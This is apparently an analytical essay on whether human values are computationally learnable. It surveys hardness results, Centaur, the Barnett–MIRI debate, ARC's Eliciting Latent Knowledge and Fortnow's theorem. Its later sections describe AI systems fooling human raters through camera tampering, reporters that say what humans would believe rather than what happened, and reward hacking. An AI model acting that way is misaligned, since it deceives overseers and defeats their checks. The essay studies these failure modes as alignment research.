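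Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to learn from examples. Others are easy to solve but hard to learn, such as RSA decryption, which is easy only for the owner of the key. So a proof that moral problems are hard to solve does not show that people's moral judgements are hard to learn, nor would a proof that the judgements are hard to learn show that the problems are hard to solve.

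Stenseke's results matter more if a developer wants a system to learn an ideal, such as which actions really have the best consequences or what people would think after unlimited reflection. If no efficient algorithm can compute the answers, no efficient reward model can match them on every case, however well it is trained, and human raters could not provide the correct labels either.

People's actual judgements come from brains with limited time. Stenseke discusses the idea that quick moral rules compress what evolution, culture and personal experience have taught people about living together. A rule that worked in the past may lead someone to miss a better option, a disadvantage he calls optimistic conservatism. A reward model trained on quick judgements would have the same weakness. Its target would at least be efficiently computable, but this does not guarantee that the target is learnable,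 because pseudorandom functions are also efficiently computable and are hard to learn.

He also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no moral language can be decidable as long as agents disagree about what moral terms mean. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. That would be an obstacle to certifying that an arbitrary program has the right understanding of "good". A PAC learner, however, only has to find a program that rarely disagrees with people on a given distribution, and it can estimate the rate of disagreement by testing a sample.

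### How much communication agreement takes

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but his argument is about communication. In his model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, must agree about $M$ objectives, such as honesty, harmlessness and privacy. Each objective $j$ has a finite set of $D_j$ possible states of the world and a function $f_j$ that gives each state a score between 0 and 1.

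For each objective, every agent starts with its own prior, which says how probable it considers each state, and with partial information about which state is the true one. The agents take turns announcing the score that they expect, and each announcement allows the others to rule out some states. They have reached agreement when, for every objective $j$ and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

$$\Pr\left(\left|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\right| \leq \varepsilon_j\right) > 1 - \delta_j,$$

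where $\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]$ is the score that agent $i$ expects, given everything it has learned. The set-up goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Nayebi allows the priors to differ.

His main lower bound is that, for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest of the tolerances $\varepsilon_j$. This is true even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. He proves stronger bounds for agents that communicate in more restricted ways. In these, $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are, and $D$ is the number of states for the objective that has the fewest.

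| How the agents communicate | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| In any way | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Their beliefs end up closer together than a fixed fraction of $\nu$ | $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |
| Each bit changes the odds between states by at most a constant factor, and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way | $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ |

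The general bound is not large for ordinary numbers of agents and objectives. Ignoring the constant factor, 100 agents trying to agree about 1,000 objectives to within 1% must exchange about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes. The bound becomes impractically large if the number of objectives, $M$, is astronomically large, for example if there are as many objectives as states of the world. Nayebi's claim about "all human values" therefore depends on people having an enormous number of values that they must settle separately. If a thousand objectives all depended on the same ten considerations, agreeing about those ten might be enough. The lower bound does not exclude this, because it shows only that some sets of objectives require that much communication.

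The factor $D$ in the last row of the table is a bigger obstacle. If it takes 100 bits to describe a state, there can be $2^{100}$ states, and no one can send that many bits. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, but the number of messages it needs grows in proportion to $D$. A PAC learner avoids this problem by assuming that the target belongs to a limited class, so the amount of data it needs depends on the size of that class rather than the number of states.

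Agents with limited computing power do much worse. In this version of the model, an agent can only look up the score of a state and draw random samples from its own prior or another agent's. It uses many layers of these samples to estimate what the others expect. Nayebi derives a running time that is exponential in the number of states, agents and objectives. In his example, two agents share a prior and have a single objective, with very loose tolerances of one half, and they must be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. The formula then gives about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ operations, which is a one followed by about 19 trillion zeros.

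This figure is an upper bound. That many operations guarantee agreement under one particular procedure, but two agents may need far fewer. Nayebi also gives a lower bound for agents who use this sort of sampling, which is easier to interpret. If two agents' priors differ only about an event with probability $\nu$, they may need about $1/\nu$ samples to notice, or about a billion samples for a hazard with a probability of one in a billion.

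He concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, meaning that a system will exploit states in which its measure of success is wrong. He recommends that developers agree on a small set of values and concentrate oversight on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. The advice makes sense, but the underlying problem is that the samples don't cover every state, and more computation on the same samples would not reveal a hazard that none of them contains.

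Nayebi's general lower bound applies only to the number of bits that agents exchange, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. Computational hardness of learning concerns the computation needed once the learner has the data. Either the communication or the computation can be huge while the other is tiny. If someone's judgements followed a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key, they could communicate all of them by sending the key, but no efficient learner could work them out from examples. Someone with a billion unrelated yes-or-no opinions would have to send a billion bits, but the learner could store them in a table.

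The model also assumes away much of what a reward model has to do. Agents with limited computing power, including the artificial ones, can look up $f_j$ for any state, so they never have to predict a missing score. Developers train reward models because people cannot answer a question about every situation, and the reward model has to predict the answers they never gave.

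## The view that human values can be learned because people learn them

Children learn what their parents want, and people who move abroad learn what their new neighbours approve of. They do this in a few years, from a limited number of examples, using only their brains. So at least one efficient learner of human values exists, and engineers may be able to build another. This argument is the intuition behind Leike and colleagues' assumption that reward models can learn what users want. It is also the most natural reply to the claim that learning values is intractable, because it needs no theory of what values are.

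If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second (estimates vary by several orders of magnitude), a ten-year-old's brain has done about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or $2^{78}$. Even if this figure is a million times too low, no child has had time for a blind search through $2^{128}$ keys. Ten-year-olds must therefore have learned whatever they know about other people's wishes with less computation than such a search needs.

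Two similar arguments prove much less. Leike and colleagues give what they call a simple existence proof that if aligned behaviour is possible at all, then some reward function leads an optimal agent to behave that way. For example, the function could reward aligned behaviour and nothing else. But a function can exist without anyone being able to find it, as a bank's secret key does. The other argument is that people make moral judgements within seconds, but pseudorandom functions are also quick to compute and are still hard to learn. The argument that human values can be learned therefore has to rest on people learning other people's values, not just on their having values of their own.

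The fact that people learn each other's values also shows only that a learner can be as accurate as people are. People make mistakes even about those they know well, and couples who have lived together for decades still give each other unwelcome presents. If friends can predict each other's judgements nine times out of ten, then some learner can reach that accuracy, but there may be no learner that can do better.

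### What a child brings to the task

Children learn other people's values with brains much like those of the people they are learning about. An artificial example shows why this similarity matters. Suppose everyone is born with the same 128-bit key $k$, and people differ only in 20 yes-or-no traits, written as a string $t$. A person with traits $t$ approves of situation $x$ exactly when $f_k(x,t)=1$, where $f_k$ is a pseudorandom function.

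A child who has $k$ in her head can try all of the roughly one million possible strings, and 27 of a neighbour's judgements are enough to identify the right one with 99% confidence. A machine that lacks $k$ can do no better than guess from any feasible number of examples. Every child in this imaginary world therefore learns the neighbours' values easily, although no efficient algorithm can learn them from the judgements alone.

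Unlike in the example, real people nearly always judge similar situations alike. But the example shows that the existence argument needs the further premise that a machine either starts with whatever lets children succeed or can acquire it efficiently. People often predict what others want by imagining themselves in the same position, using their own brain as a model of someone else's. A machine would have to be given such a model or learn one.

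Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that alignment is very hard. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, he compares the effect of a kind upbringing to that of cold weather, which makes some animals grow thicker fur. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for growing fur, and another species might not respond to it in the same way. Likewise, a kind upbringing may produce a kind adult only because children have inborn machinery that responds to it.

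Wentworth and Lorell observe in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies need only a handful of examples to learn a new word, which suggests that they have already done nearly all the work of picking out what the word could refer to. Some of that work may be inborn, and some may come from months of looking at the world. Only the inborn part is a problem for the existence argument, because a machine can also learn by observing the world.

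The genome limits how much can be inborn. It has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with motivation. The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* mentions an estimate by the neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes that the part of the brain that supplies basic drives corresponds to thousands of lines of pseudocode. If that means 5,000 lines of 100 bits each, the sample-size bound for finite classes gives about 35 million examples for 1% error at 99% confidence, which a large company could collect.

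But a short description can take a lot of computation to find. A 128-bit cryptographic key, for example, would fit into 64 letters of DNA, so the genome could hold millions of them. Anyone can download a copy of the human genome, but to read human biases off it, one would have to work out how a brain develops from it, which nobody knows how to do. So the size of the genome limits how much data a learner needs to identify the inborn biases, but not how much computation.

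It doesn't limit the length of a description of adult values either. A commenter on the essay objects that what a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward function, and that the experience takes far longer to describe. The commenter adds that a few bits would be enough with unlimited computation, because simple physical laws ultimately produce both the brain and its experience. That short description would be useless to a learner that couldn't simulate the physics.

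### Concepts that different minds share

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has championed, holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. If this is true of the concepts that human values depend on, a machine might not need a child's inborn biases. It would form those concepts anyway and would need human judgements only to find out which of them matter.

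Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent's concepts are certain to be translatable into another's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that an agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between them if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

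A latent $\Lambda'$ is *redundant* if you can work it out from either observation alone, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A latent with both properties is a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict those of a distant one.

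Their first theorem states that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. The exact case has a short proof for two observations. Given a value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these are always equal, and a quantity independent of itself must be constant. So each value of $\Lambda$ allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

When the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches of flips. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority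 in the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

In the main result, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents, both of which must mediate between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, since it trivially mediates, or $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which makes it redundant.

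To apply this to values, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two large batches of one person's judgements. Suppose that either batch is enough to identify the person's values, and that these values explain everything the batches have in common. The values are then a natural latent. Any other full explanation of the judgements must contain the same information, so an AI that modelled the person accurately would have to include the person's values.

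The key of a pseudorandom function is a natural latent by the same reasoning. Take two batches of 200 random inputs with their labels. Either batch almost certainly determines a 128-bit key, and once the key is known, the two batches are independent. But no efficient algorithm can find the key. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, but they put no limit on how long that function takes to compute. They also start from agents that already predict the observations correctly, and no efficient agent could predict the labels of a pseudorandom function. So the theorems guarantee translation between agents that have finished learning, but they don't show that the learning is feasible.

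Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist and that convergence between different minds was not the main focus of their paper, but they give an informal reason to expect such convergence. A system with limited bandwidth benefits from keeping only the smallest summary that connects its observations, and a system that must cope with missing inputs benefits from tracking information it can get from many of them. They also point out that people can talk to each other at all, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

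This evidence is mostly about concepts such as objects and categories. Human values also refer to pain, effort and control over one's own future, and a machine may have nothing like these itself. Learning to predict people could still lead it to form these concepts, because they help explain what people do. How well machines form them is an empirical question.

### How many dimensions values have

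*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values are learnable because evolution had to keep them simple. On this account, evolution compressed motivation into a few channels so that a small genetic change could alter behaviour in a limited way. People's inconsistency, which others cite as a reason values are hard to learn, would then be a side effect of the compression.

The essay supports this with a bound by Abbeel and Ng on how many demonstrations a learner needs to imitate an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features:

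$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the expert looks, about 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives:

| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

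The essay concludes that learning would be hopeless with 1,000 dimensions but might be feasible with ten. It states confidently that more dimensions make learning harder, but presents the specific numbers as uncertain.

The argument concerns the amount of data. A hundred times as many features requires only about 180 times as many demonstrations, and a class whose difficulty grows at this rate is efficiently learnable. Computational hardness could come from the features themselves, which the bound assumes the learner already has. If one of the ten features were a parity of many simpler ones, or the output of a cipher, the learner would need just as few demonstrations but might never succeed unless it was told what that feature was.

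The evolutionary part of the argument seems more relevant to hardness. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the key scrambles every output. If motivation worked that way, almost every mutation would completely change an animal's behaviour, and natural selection could not improve it step by step. A model that is partly right about inborn motives therefore probably predicts behaviour partly right, as gradient descent requires. This reasoning doesn't extend to values that people acquire from their culture, although people also have to learn those from one another through ordinary learning.

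Studies of trained models give some direct evidence about dimension, and the essay quotes two. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* splits preferences into 2,048 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each one explains. Of the first hundred directions, most of those that predict preferences well come before the fortieth. *Alignment is Localized* finds that four directions in a middle layer of a language model, which account for about 15% of the variance, reproduce nearly all of the effect of preference training. Another commenter adds research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write bad code also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. One or a few directions inside the model often control all of this behaviour.

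These results describe models that have already learned. As the sceptical commenter notes, a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction has meaning only in combination with the rest of the network. The commenter who raised emergent misalignment agrees, but replies that the whole network is still not very large. A model with eight billion weights fits in about eight gigabytes, and that includes everything else the model has learned, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less space than that. This is again a limit on the approximation's length, and the better evidence for learnability is that training found the approximation at all.

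The essay also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's predictions of one person's preferences should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. Such a result would suggest that people differ in only a few ways that a model can detect, though they might also differ in ways it misses.

### Predicting human choices

A machine that learned to predict people without having a human brain would fill the gap in the existence argument. The largest attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They kept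 the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks, so it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

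Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in the training data. When the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63 (lower is better). On logical reasoning questions, which they had left out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other kinds of task, including moral decisions.

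In one of their case studies, which directly concerns preferences, participants chose between two products, each with four expert ratings. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find choices that a simpler model had missed, which helped them arrive at a weighted average of two rules of thumb. One rule counts the positive ratings, and the other gives most weight to the most reliable expert. This formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). For this task, the concept behind the choices is close to a weighted score with a threshold, which is among the easiest classes to learn.

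Most criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls the data set valuable but disputes that the model contributes to a theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is evidence that a model works the way they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) finds the result unsurprising, since the data contain statistical regularities and the model's training is designed to pick them up. These objections matter little for a reward model, which only has to predict well. If anything, someone who finds Centaur's success unsurprising has accepted that much of human choice is easy to learn.

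Other critics found that Centaur's predictions fail outside familiar conditions. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise tests by Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur repeated lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, whereas most people manage about seven. When it failed, it lost the whole list, which people rarely do. According to a news report in *Science* (2025), it also produced superhuman reaction times. Centaur had predicted human memory better than specialised models on lists of the lengths in its training data, so it had learned how people perform on those lists but not the limits of human memory.

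Researchers also disagree about which information Centaur uses. Two groups reported that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or showed it only a participant's earlier choices. It might therefore be predicting that people will continue their earlier pattern of choices, which requires no understanding of the options. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They replaced the content of the tasks and the feedback with generic placeholders but kept the past choices. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone don't explain their success.

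Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, and eight comparable models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, the same eight ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones.

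Scores on familiar experiments fall in a narrow range that looks like a ceiling, and more data would probably not raise them much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the training data, their largest model improved by less, from 0.016 the first time to 0.008 the fourth. They suggest using such models to estimate how much of human behaviour is predictable, and treating the rest as randomness. But if some choices depended on a pseudorandom function, every model would level off at the same point and the rest would look like noise.

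Asking people the same questions twice would help distinguish such a function from real noise. If people repeat their answers 90% of the time, and not just because they remember them, then a predictor with full knowledge of those people would be right at least 90% of the time. If a model stayed at 75%, noise couldn't explain the whole gap, though a lack of data about each person still could.

Good accuracy on held-out data is easier to interpret than a ceiling. It shows that a feasible algorithm has learned the target to that accuracy on that distribution, and no hardness theorem can contradict this. The existence argument therefore no longer depends on the human brain for the choices that Centaur predicts, although Llama had already been trained on a great deal of human writing and so did not start from nothing. Held-out accuracy does not measure performance in situations that the test leaves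 out, and a high average can hide a missing part of the concept. Centaur's data also cover only a small part of what people value. They come largely from laboratory tasks about learning and decision-making and, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge, mostly from participants in rich Western countries.

### Grasping values and acting on them

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that language models have come close to solving value identification, a problem that MIRI researchers used to present as hard. Value identification means having a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. Barnett distinguishes this from an AI understanding human values, which it could do without sharing what it knows, and from an AI caring about them. He agrees that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle and always expected caring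 to be hard. But he quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task."

Barnett's evidence is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean, even when their words are ambiguous. In a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, a genie asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building throws her out. GPT-4 would identify this as a misreading of the request. Barnett concludes that people will soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's, which he considers an adequate standard.

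He reports no measurements, and his examples are ordinary questions that people ask chatbots. GPT-4 therefore supports much the same conclusion about hardness as a ten-year-old does, that the common part of human values is feasible to learn. GPT-4 is better evidence in one respect, because it doesn't have a human brain, which a child's learning may depend on.

MIRI replies that the argument was always about an AI's goals, not its knowledge. Soares recalls that people in the older discussions assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care." A system's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects its goals as long as it behaves well in training. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because all of that detail has to get into the system's goals, not just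 its picture of the world.

Barnett accepts that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares. He claims only that developers now have a function they could try to make a system care about. Critics answered that developers could always have phoned a sensible person and asked what was good, and that nobody thought this solved the problem. Others replied that the comparison is unfair, since a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

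A year later, Barnett restated his main point that language models generally carry out instructions as the user intended, unlike the machines in older thought experiments, which follow a badly specified goal to a disastrous extreme. This claim is about what models do as well as what they know, so it isn't enough to reply that a system may know what people want without caring about it. The claim leaves open whether models would still behave well in situations very different from those in training.

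Both sides assume that a sufficiently advanced AI will know what people value. Intelligence alone does not guarantee this. If some part of human values were as hard to learn as a secure cipher is to break, even a very clever system would not know it. The assumption is based on the success of children and trained models in learning values, and this evidence is weakest for rare and unfamiliar situations, about which people have made few judgements.

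## The view that training will learn an easier concept instead

On this view, hard concepts are dangerous mainly because a failure to learn them can look like success. Training a reward model always produces a reward model, however hard the intended concept is, whereas a failed search for a cryptographic key ends without a key. If the intended concept is out of reach, training produces an easier-to-learn function that fits the labels about as well as any it can find. That function may score so well that nobody notices the substitution until a system acts on its predictions.

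### Two ways to report on a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the most detailed version of this worry. In its example, an AI system controls the many locks and defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The system's predictor takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, a network learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions with the highest predicted rating.

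Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. A plan that ends with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a convincing fake looks as good on video as one that keeps the diamond safe. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have inferred that a fake would replace the diamond, so it already contains the information people need.

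An obvious remedy is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

At least two different reporters would answer perfectly in the simple cases. The direct translator translates whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

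Both reporters have zero error on the training distribution, so either would satisfy the PAC definition of success, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them. But if the raters make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better. Suppose tampering fools the raters in 100 of 10,000 training cases. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,900, so even a learner with unlimited computing power would choose the simulator.

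Christiano and colleagues mostly look for ways to favour the translator when every label is correct. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that someone could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred still gets everything right. That second reporter would fail later, when the system used a fact about transistors that no human knows.

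AI assistants might teach people such facts, but teaching them everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor did. Gradient descent may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them.

### Why predicting a person may be cheaper

When both reporters fit the labels, the training method's inductive bias determines which one is learned. To compare the reporters, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how each one depends on others. The human simulator has to contain the person's entire network and work out what the person would infer from the video. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's. The translator therefore seems simpler, so a penalty on complexity might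 be enough to select it.

The length of the translator depends on the predictor, however. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond by checking each point. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room may take many layers of translation. As developers build larger predictors, the translator may keep getting longer while the person's network stays the same size, so that beyond some point the simulator is simpler than the translator.

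A penalty on running time is more promising. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and the translator can reuse the result, whereas the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the start. But this helps only if the training cases contain inferences that are hard for the simulator and easier for the translator, and computationally hard cases don't necessarily contain them. If a case depends on the contents of an encrypted message, for instance, the predictor may not have inferred them either, and then both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could give the translator a lasting advantage.

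They also consider rewarding reporters that can answer early, before the predictor has finished computing the video. An honest reporter could report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens. Their counterexample is a careful thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point, it is still uncertain whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" whenever the diamond is safe *or* people will believe it is can therefore answer sooner than an honest one.

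The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A bad reporter can get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, this strategy also takes less than translating.

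These arguments show that training could learn an easier concept, but give little evidence of how likely that is. ARC's method is to reject a training strategy as soon as someone describes a coherent case in which it fails, even an improbable one. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and that direct translation may be the most natural way to answer questions, since the predictor already has to model the situation. The outcome depends on how closely the predictor's concepts resemble human ones. If they are nearly the same, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, the mapping between them is short, which favors the direct translator.

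In the vault example, the data fit both the translator and the simulator, and the amount of computation each requires only affects which one training picks, so this is not a case of computational hardness. The problem would be worse if the translator were computationally hard to learn, because developers could then collect labels that rule out the simulator and still not get the translator.

### Two causes with the same output

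Even without a good reporter, developers might detect tampering by examining the predictor's internal computation. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond. In cases of tampering, it predicts the same picture because someone has arranged for the camera to show it. If the two predictions arise in recognisably different ways, developers could flag any prediction that looks good but has an unusual cause.

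Paul Christiano later asked whether such a difference can always be detected efficiently. Detection is easy when, for example, a circuit outputs 1 if either condition A or condition B holds, because one can evaluate A and B separately. His hardest example comes from number theory.

Fermat's primality test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a random $a$ and testing whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

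With $a = 2$, the number 7 passes because $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7, while the number 9 fails because $2^9 = 512$ leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 9. Every prime passes for every $a$. Most composite numbers fail for many values of $a$, so trying a few values is usually enough to show that a number is composite.

The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime such as 563 also passes, but for a different reason, and the calculation doesn't show which reason applies.

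There are only 646 Carmichael numbers below one billion, compared with about 50.8 million primes. A learner that adopted Fermat's test with enough values of $a$ as its concept of "prime" would therefore misclassify fewer than one in a million randomly chosen numbers in that range. By the PAC standard, it would have learned the concept almost perfectly.

A search can still find the exceptions. Suppose someone searches for a number above 100 that passes the test and is divisible by 3. No prime meets both conditions, so the search can find only Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Similarly, a search for plans that look good and have a property that is rare among good plans may find mostly plans that involve tampering.

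The example shows that someone can have a weaker test without having a stronger one, as mathematicians did until the 1970s. It doesn't show that two causes can be impossible to distinguish, because tests other than Fermat's can efficiently tell primes from Carmichael numbers. These stronger tests are somewhat more complex than Fermat's, and Christiano doesn't know of an automatic way to get from his predictor's version of Fermat's test to one of them. Training might therefore stop at the simpler test.

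Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct causes that no known efficient method can separate. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct causes are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The claim would have to hold for all circuits, and claims that broad are usually false.

One objection is that a system that has never encountered a Carmichael number only lacks knowledge, which better training data would supply. Christiano replied that such a system can still do harm. Just as it can generate numbers until one passes Fermat's test, it can generate plans until one passes its own test for looking good. In that case even the predictor does not "know" that anything is wrong, so an honest reporter would have nothing to report. He finds this situation so strange that one might hope to prove it cannot occur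 in realistic systems.

### What a learner does with the part it cannot compute

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, shows more exactly what replaces a pattern that no efficient model can capture. He considers a model that assigns a probability to every string of $n$ bits, as a language model does when it predicts a text one token at a time. The standard measure of its failure on data from a distribution $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

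$$\text{KL}(D\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log_2 \frac{D(x)}{\mu(x)}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the model's distribution. It is the average number of extra bits per string that someone would need to encode the data with $\mu$ instead of $D$. Training a language model in the usual way reduces this quantity.

Let $D$ be the distribution of a pseudorandom generator's outputs, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution over strings of the same length. The two are far apart in KL divergence. If the generator stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits, and different seeds give different outputs, then $\text{KL}(D\,\|\,U) = 872$ bits, which is the amount of structure in each output that $U$ does not capture.

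By Fortnow's theorem, no efficient model captures a noticeable part of that structure. More exactly, suppose that $\mu$ is efficient, gives every string at least some exponentially small probability, and fits $D$ at least as well as $U$ does. Then $\text{KL}(U\,\|\,\mu)$ is negligible, so $\mu$ is almost exactly the uniform distribution.

The proof uses a function that compares the two models on each string:

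$$f(x) = \log_2 \frac{2^{-n}}{\mu(x)}.$$

The average of $f$ over the generator's outputs is $\text{KL}(D\,\|\,\mu) - \text{KL}(D\,\|\,U)$, which by assumption is at most zero. Its average over truly random strings is $\text{KL}(U\,\|\,\mu)$, which is never negative. Since $f$ is quick to compute and not too large, a noticeable gap between the two averages could be used to tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which is impossible if the generator is secure. So the averages are nearly equal, and since one is at most zero and the other at least zero, both are close to zero.

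In a blog post about the result, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to how people think about coin tosses. Physics determines how the coin lands, but nobody can work it out in time, so people call the outcome random. He sees this as a strength of machine learning. A model that can express uncertainty doesn't have to explain everything, so a part it cannot compute need not stop it from learning the rest.

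In the theorem, every string comes from a new seed, and even the best weights would not help. A person's values are more like a single fixed key. Fortnow also discusses this case, using pairs of messages and ciphertexts produced by a cipher such as AES with one key. An efficient and accurate model of these pairs exists, because its weights could contain the key, but an algorithm that learned such a model from the pairs would break the cipher.

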